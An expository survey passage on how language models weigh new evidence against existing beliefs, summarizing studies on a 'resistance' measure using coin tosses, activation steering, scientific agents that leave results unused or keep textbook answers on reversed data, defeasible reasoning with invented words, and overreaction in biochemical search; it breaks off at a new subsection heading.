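Two people are watching a coin whose chance of landing heads is unknown. One has seen 4 heads in 8 tosses and the other 32 heads in 64. If each began with a uniform prior, meaning that every possible chance of heads was equally likely, the probability of heads on the next toss after k heads in n tosses is (k + 1) / (n + 2). Both therefore predict heads with probability 0.50. The coin then lands heads in 4 of the next 16 tosses. The first person should now predict heads with probability 9/26, or about 0.35, and the second with probability 37/82, or about 0.45.

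This difference cannot arise in the website case if its two hypotheses have fixed likelihoods, because a likelihood ratio of 8 then takes the engineer's belief from 0.20 to 0.67 however she arrived at 0.20. A coin has many possible rates of heads, and a prediction of 0.50 averages over them. After 64 tosses only rates near 0.50 remain plausible, while 8 tosses leave a wide range. The engineer's likelihoods can also rest on more or less evidence. Her figure of 0.8 for a recovery could come from five earlier outages or five hundred, and one surprising outage should change it much more if it came from five.

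Resistance is the number of new observations a current belief counts for when someone weighs it against new evidence. It is 8 for the first person and 64 for the second. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures resistance in language models and calls it the weight of a belief, which is easy to confuse with the weight of evidence.

### Measuring resistance

Li and colleagues gave a model earlier evidence in which a proportion π of the tosses were heads, followed by m new tosses in which a proportion κ were heads. They varied both proportions, recorded the model's final prediction each time, and fitted:

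prediction = c + a × π + S × κ

Here a is how strongly the prediction still depends on the old evidence, S is how strongly it depends on the new evidence, and c is a constant. Resistance is then:

w = m × a / S

A Bayesian with a uniform prior who sees nπ heads in n old tosses and mκ heads in m new ones predicts heads with probability (1 + nπ + mκ) / (n + m + 2). So a = n / (n + m + 2) and S = m / (n + m + 2). The ratio a/S is n/m, so w = n. With 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 0.78, S is 0.195 and w is 64.

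Suppose a model's final prediction rises by 0.25 when the share of heads in the old tosses goes from 25 to 75 per cent, and by 0.20 when the share in the new tosses changes by the same amount. Dividing each rise by 0.50 gives a = 0.5 for the old tosses and S = 0.4 for the new ones. With 16 new tosses, w = 16 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 20, so if the model had seen 64 old tosses, it would be giving them the weight of only 20 new ones.

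Because w is a ratio, it does not change when a model states all its probabilities too close to 0.50, since this shrinks a and S by the same factor. For the same reason, two beliefs with equal resistance can still move by different amounts.

### Six ways to set the same belief

Li and colleagues experimented on nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They set the models' beliefs in six ways, two of which alter activations, the numbers a model computes internally for each token.

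| Route | What the model receives | Resistance for a Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The tosses in order, written as H and T | The number of tosses |
| Summary | The numbers of heads, tails and tosses | The stated number of tosses |
| Report | A source's figure for the probability of heads, and how often the source has been accurate | Depends on trust in the source |
| Instruction | A direction to assume a given probability | Unlimited |
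| Steering | A record, with a vector added to the activations | The same as for the record |
| Transplant | A short record, with activations copied from a record of 64 tosses | 64 |

The study used two kinds of readout. The continuation is the probability the model gives to H as the next symbol. The estimate is its answer to a question, either how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses (the expected-count question) or how probable heads is on the next toss (the next-toss question). A Bayesian's continuation and answers would all imply the same probability of heads.

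The models' continuations and expected-count estimates often responded to different evidence. Llama-3.1-8B's continuation followed the proportion of heads in a record of 64 tosses with a slope of 0.74, but the slope for its expected-count estimate was only 0.02. When a source reported a probability instead, the estimate followed it almost exactly and the continuation did not respond to it. A tester who used only one of these readouts would conclude that the model had not used evidence that clearly affected the other.

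### What 64 tosses are worth

The table gives the resistance of a belief based on 64 tosses, measured from the models' estimates when they answered without reasoning first. The correct value is 64 throughout.

| Model | Record, expected count | Summary, expected count | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 65 | 21 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
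| Gemma-3-12B | 46 | 52 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Gemma-3-27B | unreadable | unreadable | 24 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The models treated the 64 tosses as 20 to 53 tosses when given a record and as 9 to 151 when given a summary. Larger models did no better, with values off by an average factor of 2.5 in the three largest and 2.1 in the six with up to 32 billion parameters. On the next-toss question, the largest models treated a record and its summary alike, but they treated both as 21 to 32 tosses instead of 64.

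Li and colleagues also compared the two forms directly, without a formula. They paired records with summaries that had led a model to nearly the same next-toss estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models they ran themselves, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B it moved 2.5 times as far after a record, and in Qwen3-32B it moved about the same distance after either. Llama-3.1-8B is one of the four, although its resistance in the table is almost the same for both forms. Resistance is a ratio, and this model's estimate responded more strongly to both old and new tosses after a summary, so the increase cancels out.

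Some of the figures are averages over very different answers. On the expected-count question, Qwen3-235B repeated the summary's proportion unchanged in 74 per cent of its answers after new tosses, and Qwen3.5-122B did so in 36 per cent. The other answers included some that correctly pooled the two counts and some that used only the new tosses. Qwen3-235B's value of 100 therefore reflects a model that did not update at all in most of its answers, rather than a belief that changes slowly.

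Three proprietary models did better, though in a slightly different format. Whether 64 tosses were presented as a record or a summary, Gemini 4 Argon valued them at 58 to 64 tosses and Claude Opus 5.5 at 66. GPT-6 Sol valued a record at 67 to 72 but a summary at only 39 to 49. Claude's reasoning cannot be switched off, so its result does not show how it would do without reasoning. Li and colleagues switched reasoning off for the other two, but Gemini still used some on 5 per cent of prompts. The finding that larger models did no better therefore applies to the open-weight models and may not hold for the strongest current systems.

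### Strength and weight in human judgement

The number of tosses reported in a summary had little effect on the smallest models. When it rose from 8 to 64, the resistance of their expected-count estimates should have grown eightfold, but it changed by a factor of between 0.7 and 3.5. People make a similar mistake. In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (2012, first published in 1992), the psychologists Griffin and Tversky distinguished the strength of evidence from its weight. Strength is how extreme the evidence is, as measured by the proportion of heads in a sample or the warmth of a letter of recommendation. Weight is how reliable it is, which depends on things like the size of the sample or the credibility of the letter's writer.

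Suppose a coin lands heads either 60 or 40 per cent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60 per cent by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Four heads in 5 tosses give a likelihood ratio of 1.5³, or 3.4. Twenty-two heads in 40 tosses give 1.5⁴, or 5.1. The larger sample is stronger evidence for 60 per cent, although 55 per cent heads is much less striking than 80 per cent.

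Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, reports that people in the experiments attended too much to the strength of evidence and too little to its weight. They were overconfident when a small sample had an extreme proportion and underconfident when a large sample had a moderate one. He proposed that this bias explains two findings that seem to conflict. Edwards's subjects saw long series of moderately lopsided draws and revised their beliefs too little, while the researchers Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied were too sure that a clear effect in a small study would appear again.

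The explanation does not fit all the poker-chip results. In Phillips and Edwards's larger group, ten chips drawn from an 85 per cent bag were a small and usually very lopsided sample, so the explanation predicts overconfidence. The subjects were instead more conservative with that bag than with any other.

Sample-size neglect doesn't describe every language model either. Someone who neglects sample size would treat summaries of 8 and 64 tosses almost alike, but Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B responded to the stated number of tosses. On the expected-count question, they gave a summary of 64 tosses too much weight against new evidence.

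### The question and the layout

The choice of question should not affect what the evidence is worth, but it changed the results considerably. With Qwen3-32B, a summary was five times as resistant to new evidence as a record on the expected-count question, but slightly less resistant than the record on the next-toss question.

The effect on reported probabilities was larger still. When a source had stated the probability of heads, Llama-3.1-8B did not revise its expected-count estimate after 16 new tosses, but its next-toss estimate had a resistance of 54. Qwen3-8B's resistance was 288 on the expected-count question and 10 on the next-toss question. When the probability came from an instruction, no model revised its expected-count estimate, but four revised their next-toss estimates, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which treated the instruction as worth about 50 tosses.

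No single level of resistance to new evidence is correct, because a Bayesian would trust a reliable source at first and then abruptly stop once the evidence contradicted it. Suppose a source that is right 95 per cent of the time puts the probability of heads at 0.75, and is uninformative when it is wrong. The probability that the source is right rises to 0.99 if the next 16 tosses include 12 heads. If they include only 4, it falls to 0.01, and the predicted probability of heads drops from 0.74 to 0.28. Of the six models that Li and colleagues tested for this, only Qwen3-32B both discounted an unreliable source at the start and abandoned that source's figure more readily when the tosses contradicted it.

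Where the new tosses appeared on the page also mattered. Li and colleagues added 16 tosses to a record of 64, either on a new line labeled as new observations or at the end of the same line. The table gives the sensitivity S of each model's continuation. A Bayesian would have an S of 0.20.

| Model | New line | Record's own line |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 0.08 |
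| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.76 | 0.18 |

Two of the models almost ignored tosses on the same line as the record, and all three overreacted to the same tosses on a new line. Qwen3.8-27B's continuation exaggerated the old record, which was still worth 111 tosses by comparison, even though the model's 0.18 looks nearly correct. As in Liu and colleagues' experiment with split documents, the layout affected how much the same content counted.

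### Steered beliefs

A steering vector is a list of numbers that someone adds to a model's activations to push its output in a chosen direction. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, compared its effect with that of evidence in the prompt. They gave models up to 128 examples of an assistant answering yes-or-no questions in character, for instance as a narcissist, and measured the probability that the model would answer a new question the same way. They treated this probability as the model's belief that the character was the one to play. With the terms relabelled to avoid a clash with the formula for resistance, their equation is:

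log-odds = b + s + γ × N^(1−α)

The model's log-odds for the belief that the examples support are the sum of its prior b, the shift s from steering, and the effect of the N examples. The shift s is proportional to the strength of the steering vector, and the effect of the examples depends on two constants fitted to the data, γ and α. If α is 0.5, this effect grows with the square root of N, so each example adds less than the one before, and 64 examples have only eight times the effect of one. With b = −4, γ = 1 and no steering, the model needs 16 examples to reach even odds. A steering vector that adds 2 to the log-odds cuts that to 4.

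The equation predicted Llama-3.1-8B's answers across five characters, with a correlation of 0.98, at steering strengths not used to fit it. It works only within limits, because very strong vectors pushed the answers towards chance and steering had no clear effect in some other models. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the equation to average behaviour, not individual answers.

The equation implies that the same new evidence can change two equally strong beliefs by different amounts. With the same constants, 64 examples raise the log-odds by 8, and a strong enough steering vector could do the same with no examples. Sixteen more examples would then add 4 to the steered belief but only 0.9 to the belief built from examples. Bigelow and colleagues used only examples that supported the character, so they did not test how a steered belief responds to contrary ones.

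Li and colleagues tested this with coin tosses. They took the average difference in activations between records with 75 and 25 per cent heads, and added it once, at the last few positions of a 16-toss record. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed the prediction about as much as a real difference in the tosses would. After 16 new tosses, at most 12 per cent of that change remained, while real records kept 42 per cent of their effect. In Qwen3-8B, at most 24 per cent remained, compared with 43 per cent for real records. A passage of the same length about a town library did not remove the change in either model, so the removal was due to the new tosses rather than the extra text.

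In Qwen3.8-27B, the added belief kept 34 to 61 per cent of its effect, compared with 29 per cent for a real record. It may have lasted because three-quarters of the model's layers carry a running state forward instead of attending to earlier tokens. Li and colleagues steered no other model of this design, so they could not separate the effect of the design from that of other differences between the models.

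Bigelow and colleagues kept their vector in place while the model read the examples. When Li and colleagues did the same, the vector had an effect that new tosses did not remove. As the number of new tosses increased, this effect stayed constant in Llama-3.1-8B, as the equation assumes, but grew in Qwen3.8-27B.

Attempts to increase the resistance itself failed. Adding the average difference in activations between records of 64 and 8 tosses to a short record left its resistance at 3 to 5 in Llama-3.1-8B and 2 to 3 in Qwen3.8-27B, far below the 17 and 21 of a real long record. Transplanting activations from the end of a long record did not help either.

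### Do models keep a count?

Li and colleagues propose that the open-weight models make a new estimate from the text in their context each time they answer, rather than keeping a count of the evidence behind a belief. A belief's resistance to new evidence would then depend on what the model recovers from that text. This would explain why the layout and the question matter, and why a steered belief is so easy to change when there are no tosses to support it.

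The most direct test hid the first 48 tosses of a 64-toss record from all the text after the record. Llama-3.1-8B had still processed the last 16 tosses with the first 48 in view, so it could have carried a count forward. But the record's influence on the prediction fell to 34 per cent of what it had been, and resistance to new evidence fell from 14.4 to 4.2. This is consistent with the model re-reading the record, but the result comes from one model, and because influence and resistance fell together, it cannot rule out a separate store of resistance. The lasting steered belief in Qwen3.8-27B is harder to explain by re-reading alone.

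When three of the open-weight models wrote out their reasoning before answering, 64 tosses were worth 58 to 67, whether they came as a record or a summary. Without reasoning, the values for the same models ranged from 16 to 107. The models nearly always wrote down the old count, added the new one and calculated a proportion from the total. They sometimes miscounted a long record, and their answer then usually matched the wrong count rather than the true one. For Qwen3.8-27B, this happened in 179 of 183 such cases. This shows that the models can use a count once it is in the text, but it doesn't show how they produce an answer without one.

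Li and colleagues also made seven predictions before running the three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters. Testing each prediction on each model gave 21 checks, of which 8 succeeded, 6 failed and 7 could not be evaluated. Predictions that resistance would change with the question and the form of the evidence held in five of six checks, although one difference was in the opposite direction to that in the smaller models. More specific predictions, such as how a summary's resistance would grow with its count, held in only three of eight. The broad finding that resistance depends on the question and the form of the evidence is therefore better supported than any rule about which form will make a belief more resistant.

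### Limits of the coin task

Resistance is easy to define for a coin because every toss is independent and counts equally, and two numbers summarize everything relevant about past tosses. In the website case, the site's return, a disk error and a strange login have different likelihood ratios, so it makes little sense to measure a belief's resistance in observations. We would instead have to measure how many decibans of contrary evidence it would take to change the engineer's diagnosis.

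The results still raise a practical concern for systems that save space by replacing a long history with a summary. With the summary, the model may give the same answer as with the full history but be more or less likely to change it later. Because the error can go either way, no fixed correction would remove it. But Li and colleagues did not test real memory systems or beliefs that a model acquired in training. They suggest training two models to make the same prediction, one from examples and the other from the stated probability, and then checking whether contrary evidence changes both predictions at the same rate.

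## Cases in which contrary evidence left the conclusion standing

Three studies from 2026 gave models scientific work on subjects they had already read a great deal about, such as genes and physical laws, and report cases in which models kept a conclusion despite contrary results. A fourth study found the same failure with invented words, about which the models could have no background knowledge. In a fifth, on chemistry and biology, models changed their beliefs too readily.

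### Results that agents collected and did not use

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran language-model agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. An agent is a model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the output and chooses the next step. Some tasks follow a set procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others require the agent to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents and watching for precipitates. The three models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, none of which is among the strongest today.

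The researchers then examined a sample of traces, the written records of individual runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled steps in each trace as a hypothesis, a test, evidence, a judgement, an update or a commitment to a conclusion. It also linked related steps, such as a result and the hypothesis it contradicts, and had to quote the trace to support every label and link. The researchers defined patterns of good and bad reasoning in the resulting diagrams of these steps and links, and counted the traces that contained each pattern.

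| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent gathers a result and proceeds without using it | 68% |
| The agent never updates a belief | 71% |
| The agent states a hypothesis but designs no test of it | 53% |
| The agent revises a belief after a refutation | 26% |
| Several independent tests bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

The 68 per cent is a share of traces, not of evidence, and a long trace that used nine results and overlooked a tenth would presumably count. The 26 per cent does not measure how often agents revised a belief after a result refuted it, because an agent whose first hypothesis passes every test has nothing to revise. Only 29 per cent of traces contain any update, but if every revision after a refutation counts as an update, most of those traces contain such a revision.

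Agents left evidence unused in 82 per cent of traces on procedural tasks and in 60 per cent on hypothesis-driven tasks. Many results in a procedure only confirm that a step worked, so ignoring them may do no harm. The rate on hypothesis-driven tasks is more worrying because those tasks depend on interpreting results. On the hardest versions of two of them, even the best combination of model and software scored below 60 per cent.

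Experts checked the labels on 25 traces and agreed with Claude 95.7 per cent of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. But the labels describe only what an agent wrote, and an agent could have taken a result into account without mentioning it.

### Reversing the data behind a question

A trace also does not show how much weight a result deserved. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, avoided this problem by editing the data so that they knew the correct response in advance. They used 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a biology benchmark. Each question comes with data from a published study that measured the activity of many genes in individual cells, and a simple statistic calculated from those data can determine the answer.

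One question asks which gene served as a marker for endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7, and the data support PECAM1. Zhang and Li made three further versions of the file:

- In the control version, they shuffled the rows and columns and renamed the cells and donors, which leaves the evidence intact.
- In the withdrawn version, they deleted PECAM1.
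- In the reversed version, they swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so the data support PAX7.

Each run started fresh and saw only one version of the data. So an agent that "kept" its answer gave the same answer as a separate run on different data, rather than refusing to retract something it had already said.

To satisfy Zhang and Li's main measure, evidence-grounded accuracy, an agent must answer correctly on the original data. On the withdrawn version, it must change its answer or state that the data are insufficient to answer the question. On the reversed version, it must also give the answer that the data now support.

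| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The three Claude models averaged 95 per cent accuracy but only 41 per cent evidence-grounded accuracy. Random variation does not explain the difference, since the agents' answers on the control version matched their original answers 98 per cent of the time, the same rate as when they ran twice on the same data.

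The 41 per cent figure combines two different kinds of failure. Deleting PECAM1 removes the evidence for it without adding any against it. An agent can still rule out the other three genes and choose PECAM1 by elimination, which is sound reasoning when it must pick one of four options. When Zhang and Li added the option that the data were insufficient, the Claude agents chose it in 57 per cent of runs on withdrawn data and in none on intact data. Much of the apparent failure to update after a deletion therefore came from the answer format.

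The reversed files are a better test of contrary evidence. The Claude agents followed the data in 61 per cent of these runs and kept the original answer in 30 per cent. In one run, Opus 5.5 found the gene HES1 in only 1 per cent of the relevant cells and chose it anyway, explaining that it had ruled out the alternatives. The benchmark gives credit for keeping the original answer, because it uses the same answer key whatever the data contain.

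### Hiding the gene names

Agents might keep an answer because they cannot analyse the data, or because what they already know outweighs it. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in ten of the questions and their data with a meaningless code, leaving the measurements unchanged. The table gives the averages for the three Claude models.

| | Real names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
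| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with original data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed data | 58% | 93% |
| Kept the original answer on reversed data | 36% | 4% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

When the names were hidden, the agents could no longer answer from memory. They still analysed the original data almost as well as before, and they nearly always followed the reversed data. The two GPT models changed in the same way. Lack of skill therefore cannot explain most of the failures on these questions, and prior knowledge is the most likely cause.

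In the main experiment, the Claude agents followed reversed data in 62 per cent of runs on questions they had answered correctly without data, and in 57 per cent of runs on the other questions. If knowing the answer caused the resistance, the first figure should have been lower than the second. But the two groups contain different questions, so this comparison is less controlled than the one made by hiding the names.

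### When keeping the textbook answer is reasonable

PECAM1 is a well-known marker of endothelial cells, and one odd file should not overturn that. Suppose a biologist thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the textbooks have confused PECAM1 with PAX7, and a one-in-10,000 chance that someone has swapped two columns in her file. Either error would produce the reversed pattern. After seeing that pattern, she should consider a swap 100 times as probable as a textbook mistake, and still be about 99% sure that PECAM1 is the marker.

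She would also be right, because Zhang and Li did swap the values. One run of Claude Sonnet 5 reached a similar conclusion about RHO, the gene for the light-sensitive pigment in the eye's rod cells. The edited file showed RHO as far more active in cone cells, so the agent decided that the column was probably mislabelled and answered "rods" from known biology. Zhang and Li object that agents apply this suspicion only to evidence that contradicts the expected answer. But some selectivity is correct, because a result that a working source would almost never produce is more likely to come from a faulty one, as Noor and Yang's account of mistrust implies.

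This defence fails if the question is about what these data show, because PAX7 has the endothelial pattern in the reversed file whatever the textbooks say. The PECAM1 question could be about either the data or the underlying biology, since it asks which marker identified the cells in a particular tissue. The agents did better when they had to state whether the data supported their answer. Only 13 per cent of runs that kept the original answer on reversed data claimed full support, compared with 84 per cent of runs that followed the data.

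Zhang and Li give two reasons to doubt that the agents were being sensibly cautious. Most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict, whereas a scientist who suspected a swapped column would report it. The agents also followed only 67 per cent of reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types.

The second reason is weaker than it looks. This 67 per cent comes from the seven questions about cell proportions, and the Claude agents followed the reversal every time on four of them. On two of the other three, Zhang and Li accept that a second method of analysis is defensible. On the remaining question, the agents never followed the data, and no defensible second method accounts for this.

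Hiding the names shows that prior knowledge caused the resistance, but it doesn't show that the resistance was irrational either. A perfectly rational reader would also follow reversed data more often once nothing in the file looked wrong.

### Altered laws of physics

One way to remove this ambiguity is to ask a model only what law a set of observations follows. In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, Chauhan (2026) simulated physical systems that obey either a familiar law or a slightly altered one. A Claude Code agent with tools for numerical analysis received a table of observations and had to report the law. The prompts used neutral variable names and never mentioned gravity or springs, so the agent had no reason to think the data misdescribed a real system.

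Chauhan points out that the observations still have to outweigh the agent's prior. If that prior favours the familiar law by 1,000 to 1, the observations must favour the altered law by more than 30 decibans. Such a prior can be reasonable even for an unnamed system, because simple exponents like 1 and 2 are common in physics.

One check tested whether the agent's equation matched the law that generated the data. A second tested whether it predicted how the system would continue and how it would behave from a new starting point.

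| System | Familiar law | Altered law | Altered law recovered | Predictions accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Force grows with distance | Distance to the power 1.3 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gravity | Force falls with distance squared | Distance to the power 2.3 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Drag | Force grows with speed | Speed to the power 1.6 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Pendulum | Depends on the sine of the angle | Extra effect at large angles | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

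In 20 trials with altered laws, including three from two other systems, the agent recovered the law five times. It succeeded in both trials with familiar laws, but two trials are too few for a comparison, so the results do not establish that knowledge of familiar laws hindered it. Chauhan had graded only 22 of the 60 planned trials and explicitly does not claim that prior knowledge had an effect.

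In one drag trial, the agent reported the familiar exponent of 1, a linear law, because it was simpler, although its own analysis pointed to about 1.54, close to the true 1.6. This resembles a refusal to revise, but whether it was a mistake depends on how much better 1.54 fitted. The linear law predicted the withheld data within the allowed error, so the two laws may have been hard to tell apart. If both fitted the observations almost equally well, simplicity was a reasonable way to choose. Chauhan planned to check whether the data could distinguish the laws but had not finished.

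In the gravity trials, the data contained a highly diagnostic feature. Under an inverse-square law, a planet's closest approach to its star occurs at the same point on every orbit, but with an exponent of 2.3, that point shifts from one orbit to the next. In one run, the agent used this shift to reject the inverse-square law, one of the best-known laws in physics, and estimated an exponent of 2.30.

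### Invented words and explicit rules

Prior knowledge cannot explain every failure to revise. In *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026), the facts concern meaningless words such as "Kitylu" and "Atool". A conversation might begin with the facts that Kitylus are normally Deraw and that Atool is a Kitylu, so Atool is Deraw by default. If an update then makes Atool an exception, that conclusion no longer holds. After each update, the model must say whether the conclusion follows, answering yes, no or unknown. A program works out the correct answer from the rules.

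The main comparison covers turns on which the model had just answered yes and the update either supported or defeated that answer. GPT-5.1 was right on about 97 per cent of the supporting turns but on only 3.5 per cent of those where it had to change yes to no. Sadhu and colleagues call this difference, here about 94 percentage points, the bias gap. They measured it for default rules, as in the Atool example, and for inheritance, where members of a category share its properties unless something blocks them. The last column gives the share of conversations about default rules in which the correct answer changed but the model kept its first answer.

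| Model | Gap, default rules (points) | Gap, inheritance (points) | Kept its first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 30 | 48% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 60 | 32 | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55 | 36 | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 | 48 | 12% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9 | 25 | 5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8 | 18 | 12% |
| Gemma-4-26B | −1 | 31 | 3% |
| Qwen3-32B with extended thinking | 1 | 7 | 3% |

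A gap like this can arise without attachment to an earlier answer. A model that always said yes would be right on every supporting turn and wrong on every defeating one, giving a gap of 100 points. But a general habit of saying yes probably isn't the whole explanation, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini had much smaller gaps on inheritance, where the same three answers were available.

The low scores may also hide some partial revisions, because "unknown" counts as wrong when the correct answer is no, just as "yes" does. Sadhu and colleagues describe models that still answered yes, but GPT-5-mini kept its first answer in only 2 per cent of the conversations in which the truth changed. It evidently changed its answer at some point in the rest, even though it was right on only 20.3 per cent of the turns that called for a change from yes to no.

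When updates in the inheritance conversations were irrelevant, GPT-5.1 wrongly changed its answer less than 1 per cent of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B did so more than a third of the time. But GPT-5.1 also tended to keep its answer when an exception should have changed it, which was a serious fault. Comparing versions of Qwen3-32B suggests that reasoning before answering can help, since extended thinking almost removed the model's gap on default rules. Such reasoning is not always enough, because GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers and had a gap of 67 points.

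### Correct labels beside unrevised answers

In the conversations about default rules, the models also had to say whether the update had strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. On the turns that required a change from yes to no, GPT-5-mini correctly chose "weakened" 95.4 per cent of the time but gave the right conclusion only 20.3 per cent of the time. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1 per cent for "weakened" and 14.9 per cent for the conclusion. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that these models recognize the force of the evidence but do not apply it.

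Llama's labels support this less than they appear to. When a conclusion had already failed and the update was irrelevant but sounded negative, the model still chose "weakened" 83.9 per cent of the time. It chose that label almost as often when the label was wrong as when it was right, so it was probably responding to the negative wording.

The order of the questions also matters. In the standard version, the model answered the question about the conclusion first, so a correct label came too late to affect that answer. Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order to see whether the model could label the update correctly before considering the conclusion. The table gives the share of defeating updates that four models labelled correctly.

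| Model | Conclusion asked first | Effect asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.0% | 26.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 88.7% | 20.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 73.2% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.3% | 41.4% |

The labels became much worse, and for most models so did the conclusions. Qwen3-32B's bias gap rose from 67 to 82 points. Gemma-4-26B, which had seemed unbiased on default rules, now had a gap of 26 points. The models apparently judged the update better when they considered the conclusion, even if they got the conclusion wrong. A correct label in the standard order therefore does not prove that the model independently understood the evidence and then failed to use it.

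### Overreaction in biochemical search

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* reports the opposite error. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched for the best option in seven datasets from chemistry, biology and materials science. In one, they looked for the best combination of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature for a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, they chose five of the 1,728 combinations and saw the results.

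The researchers varied how much the models could draw on prior knowledge. One prompt gave the full chemical names, another replaced the names with labels such as "ligand_1" but kept general chemical properties, and a third disguised the problem as a choice among things like cars, animals and trees.

The researchers measured beliefs in two ways. They used GPT-5-mini to estimate, from each model's reasoning, the probability the model gave to each ingredient being in the best combination. They also inferred beliefs from how often each ingredient appeared in the experiments the model chose. The two measures correlated at 0.76. One dataset was left out because its options did not suit this method.

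One test of these beliefs was the Martingale Score, a slope that should be zero for a rational agent. A negative slope means that high beliefs tend to fall and low ones to rise, which the researchers interpret as overreaction. Their other measure compares two quantities:

movement = the sum of the squared changes in probability

uncertainty = 1 − the sum of the squared probabilities

On average, the movement in a Bayesian's belief equals the fall in her uncertainty. In the website case, the engineer's belief will go from 0.20 to either 0.667 or 0.053. Her expected movement is about 0.14, and so is the expected fall in her uncertainty. If her belief instead went from 0.50 to 0.80 and back to 0.50, the movement would be 0.36 with no fall in uncertainty. One such reversal could be bad luck, but movement that consistently exceeds the fall in uncertainty indicates overreaction.

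Errors in measuring beliefs can produce the same signs. If one reading happens to be too high, the next will tend to be lower, as if the agent had changed its mind. The researchers therefore used an earlier reading of each belief to estimate the slope, and subtracted an estimate of the noise from the movement. They tested the method on simulated rational agents with noisy readings. The uncorrected slope was −0.035, wrongly suggesting overreaction, while the corrected slope was 0.002, which was indistinguishable from zero. Measurement error also pushes the score away from entrenchment, so it cannot explain the entrenchment that He and colleagues found.

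After the correction, all the models still overreacted on every dataset and with all three prompts. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as in later rounds. The researchers conclude that the models were not clinging to their priors in this setting. The correction assumes that reading errors are independent between rounds, which may not hold if GPT-5-mini repeatedly misreads a model in the same way.

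Although the models overreacted to the results, they mostly chose combinations similar to those they had already tested, even when they wrote in their reasoning that they intended to explore. A tester who looked only at which combinations they chose could wrongly conclude that they were ignoring the results.

### What could explain the opposite results

The models in the search study probably had weaker prior beliefs about the answers. They knew the general chemistry but apparently not the best combinations, and the researchers dropped a dataset that the models seemed to have memorized. In Zhang and Li's test, the Claude agents could answer 83 per cent of the questions without data. The evidence also differed, since a disappointing yield from one ligand is ordinary, but a file in which PAX7 marks endothelial cells looks like an error. Background knowledge alone does not prevent overreaction,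 however, because the models in the search study overreacted to a similar degree whether or not the prompt contained chemical names.

The evidence also differed in strength. A few noisy results from a chemical search over hundreds or thousands of combinations are weak evidence of which is best, while an exception in Sadhu and colleagues' conversations disproves the conclusion. Phillips and Edwards's larger group overreacted to the least diagnostic poker chips and underreacted to the others. If language models behave similarly, the same model could overreact to the noisy search results and underreact to the decisive exception.

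The measures could give opposite results for the same update. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.999 and then sees evidence that favours the alternative by a factor of 10. The correct posterior is 0.990. If the model falls to 0.90, it has cut its odds by a factor of about 110 when the evidence justified a factor of 10, but it still gives the same answer. It would appear to ignore the evidence on a multiple-choice test and to overreact on a test that measures the change in its probabilities.

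The search study has no named model in common with the other four, so differences between the models may explain some of the contrast. They cannot explain all of it, because hiding the gene names made the same agents follow reversed data that they had often resisted.

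## Which step fails between a result and a conclusion

A model that keeps blaming the disk after the website comes back may have overlooked the result, misjudged what each hypothesis predicted, or failed to act on a correct comparison. Audits of scientific agents can show that a result went unused, but they can't separate these causes unless the auditors know how strong the evidence was. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having models investigate artificial systems whose workings only the researchers knew.

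### A hidden fault in an artificial organism

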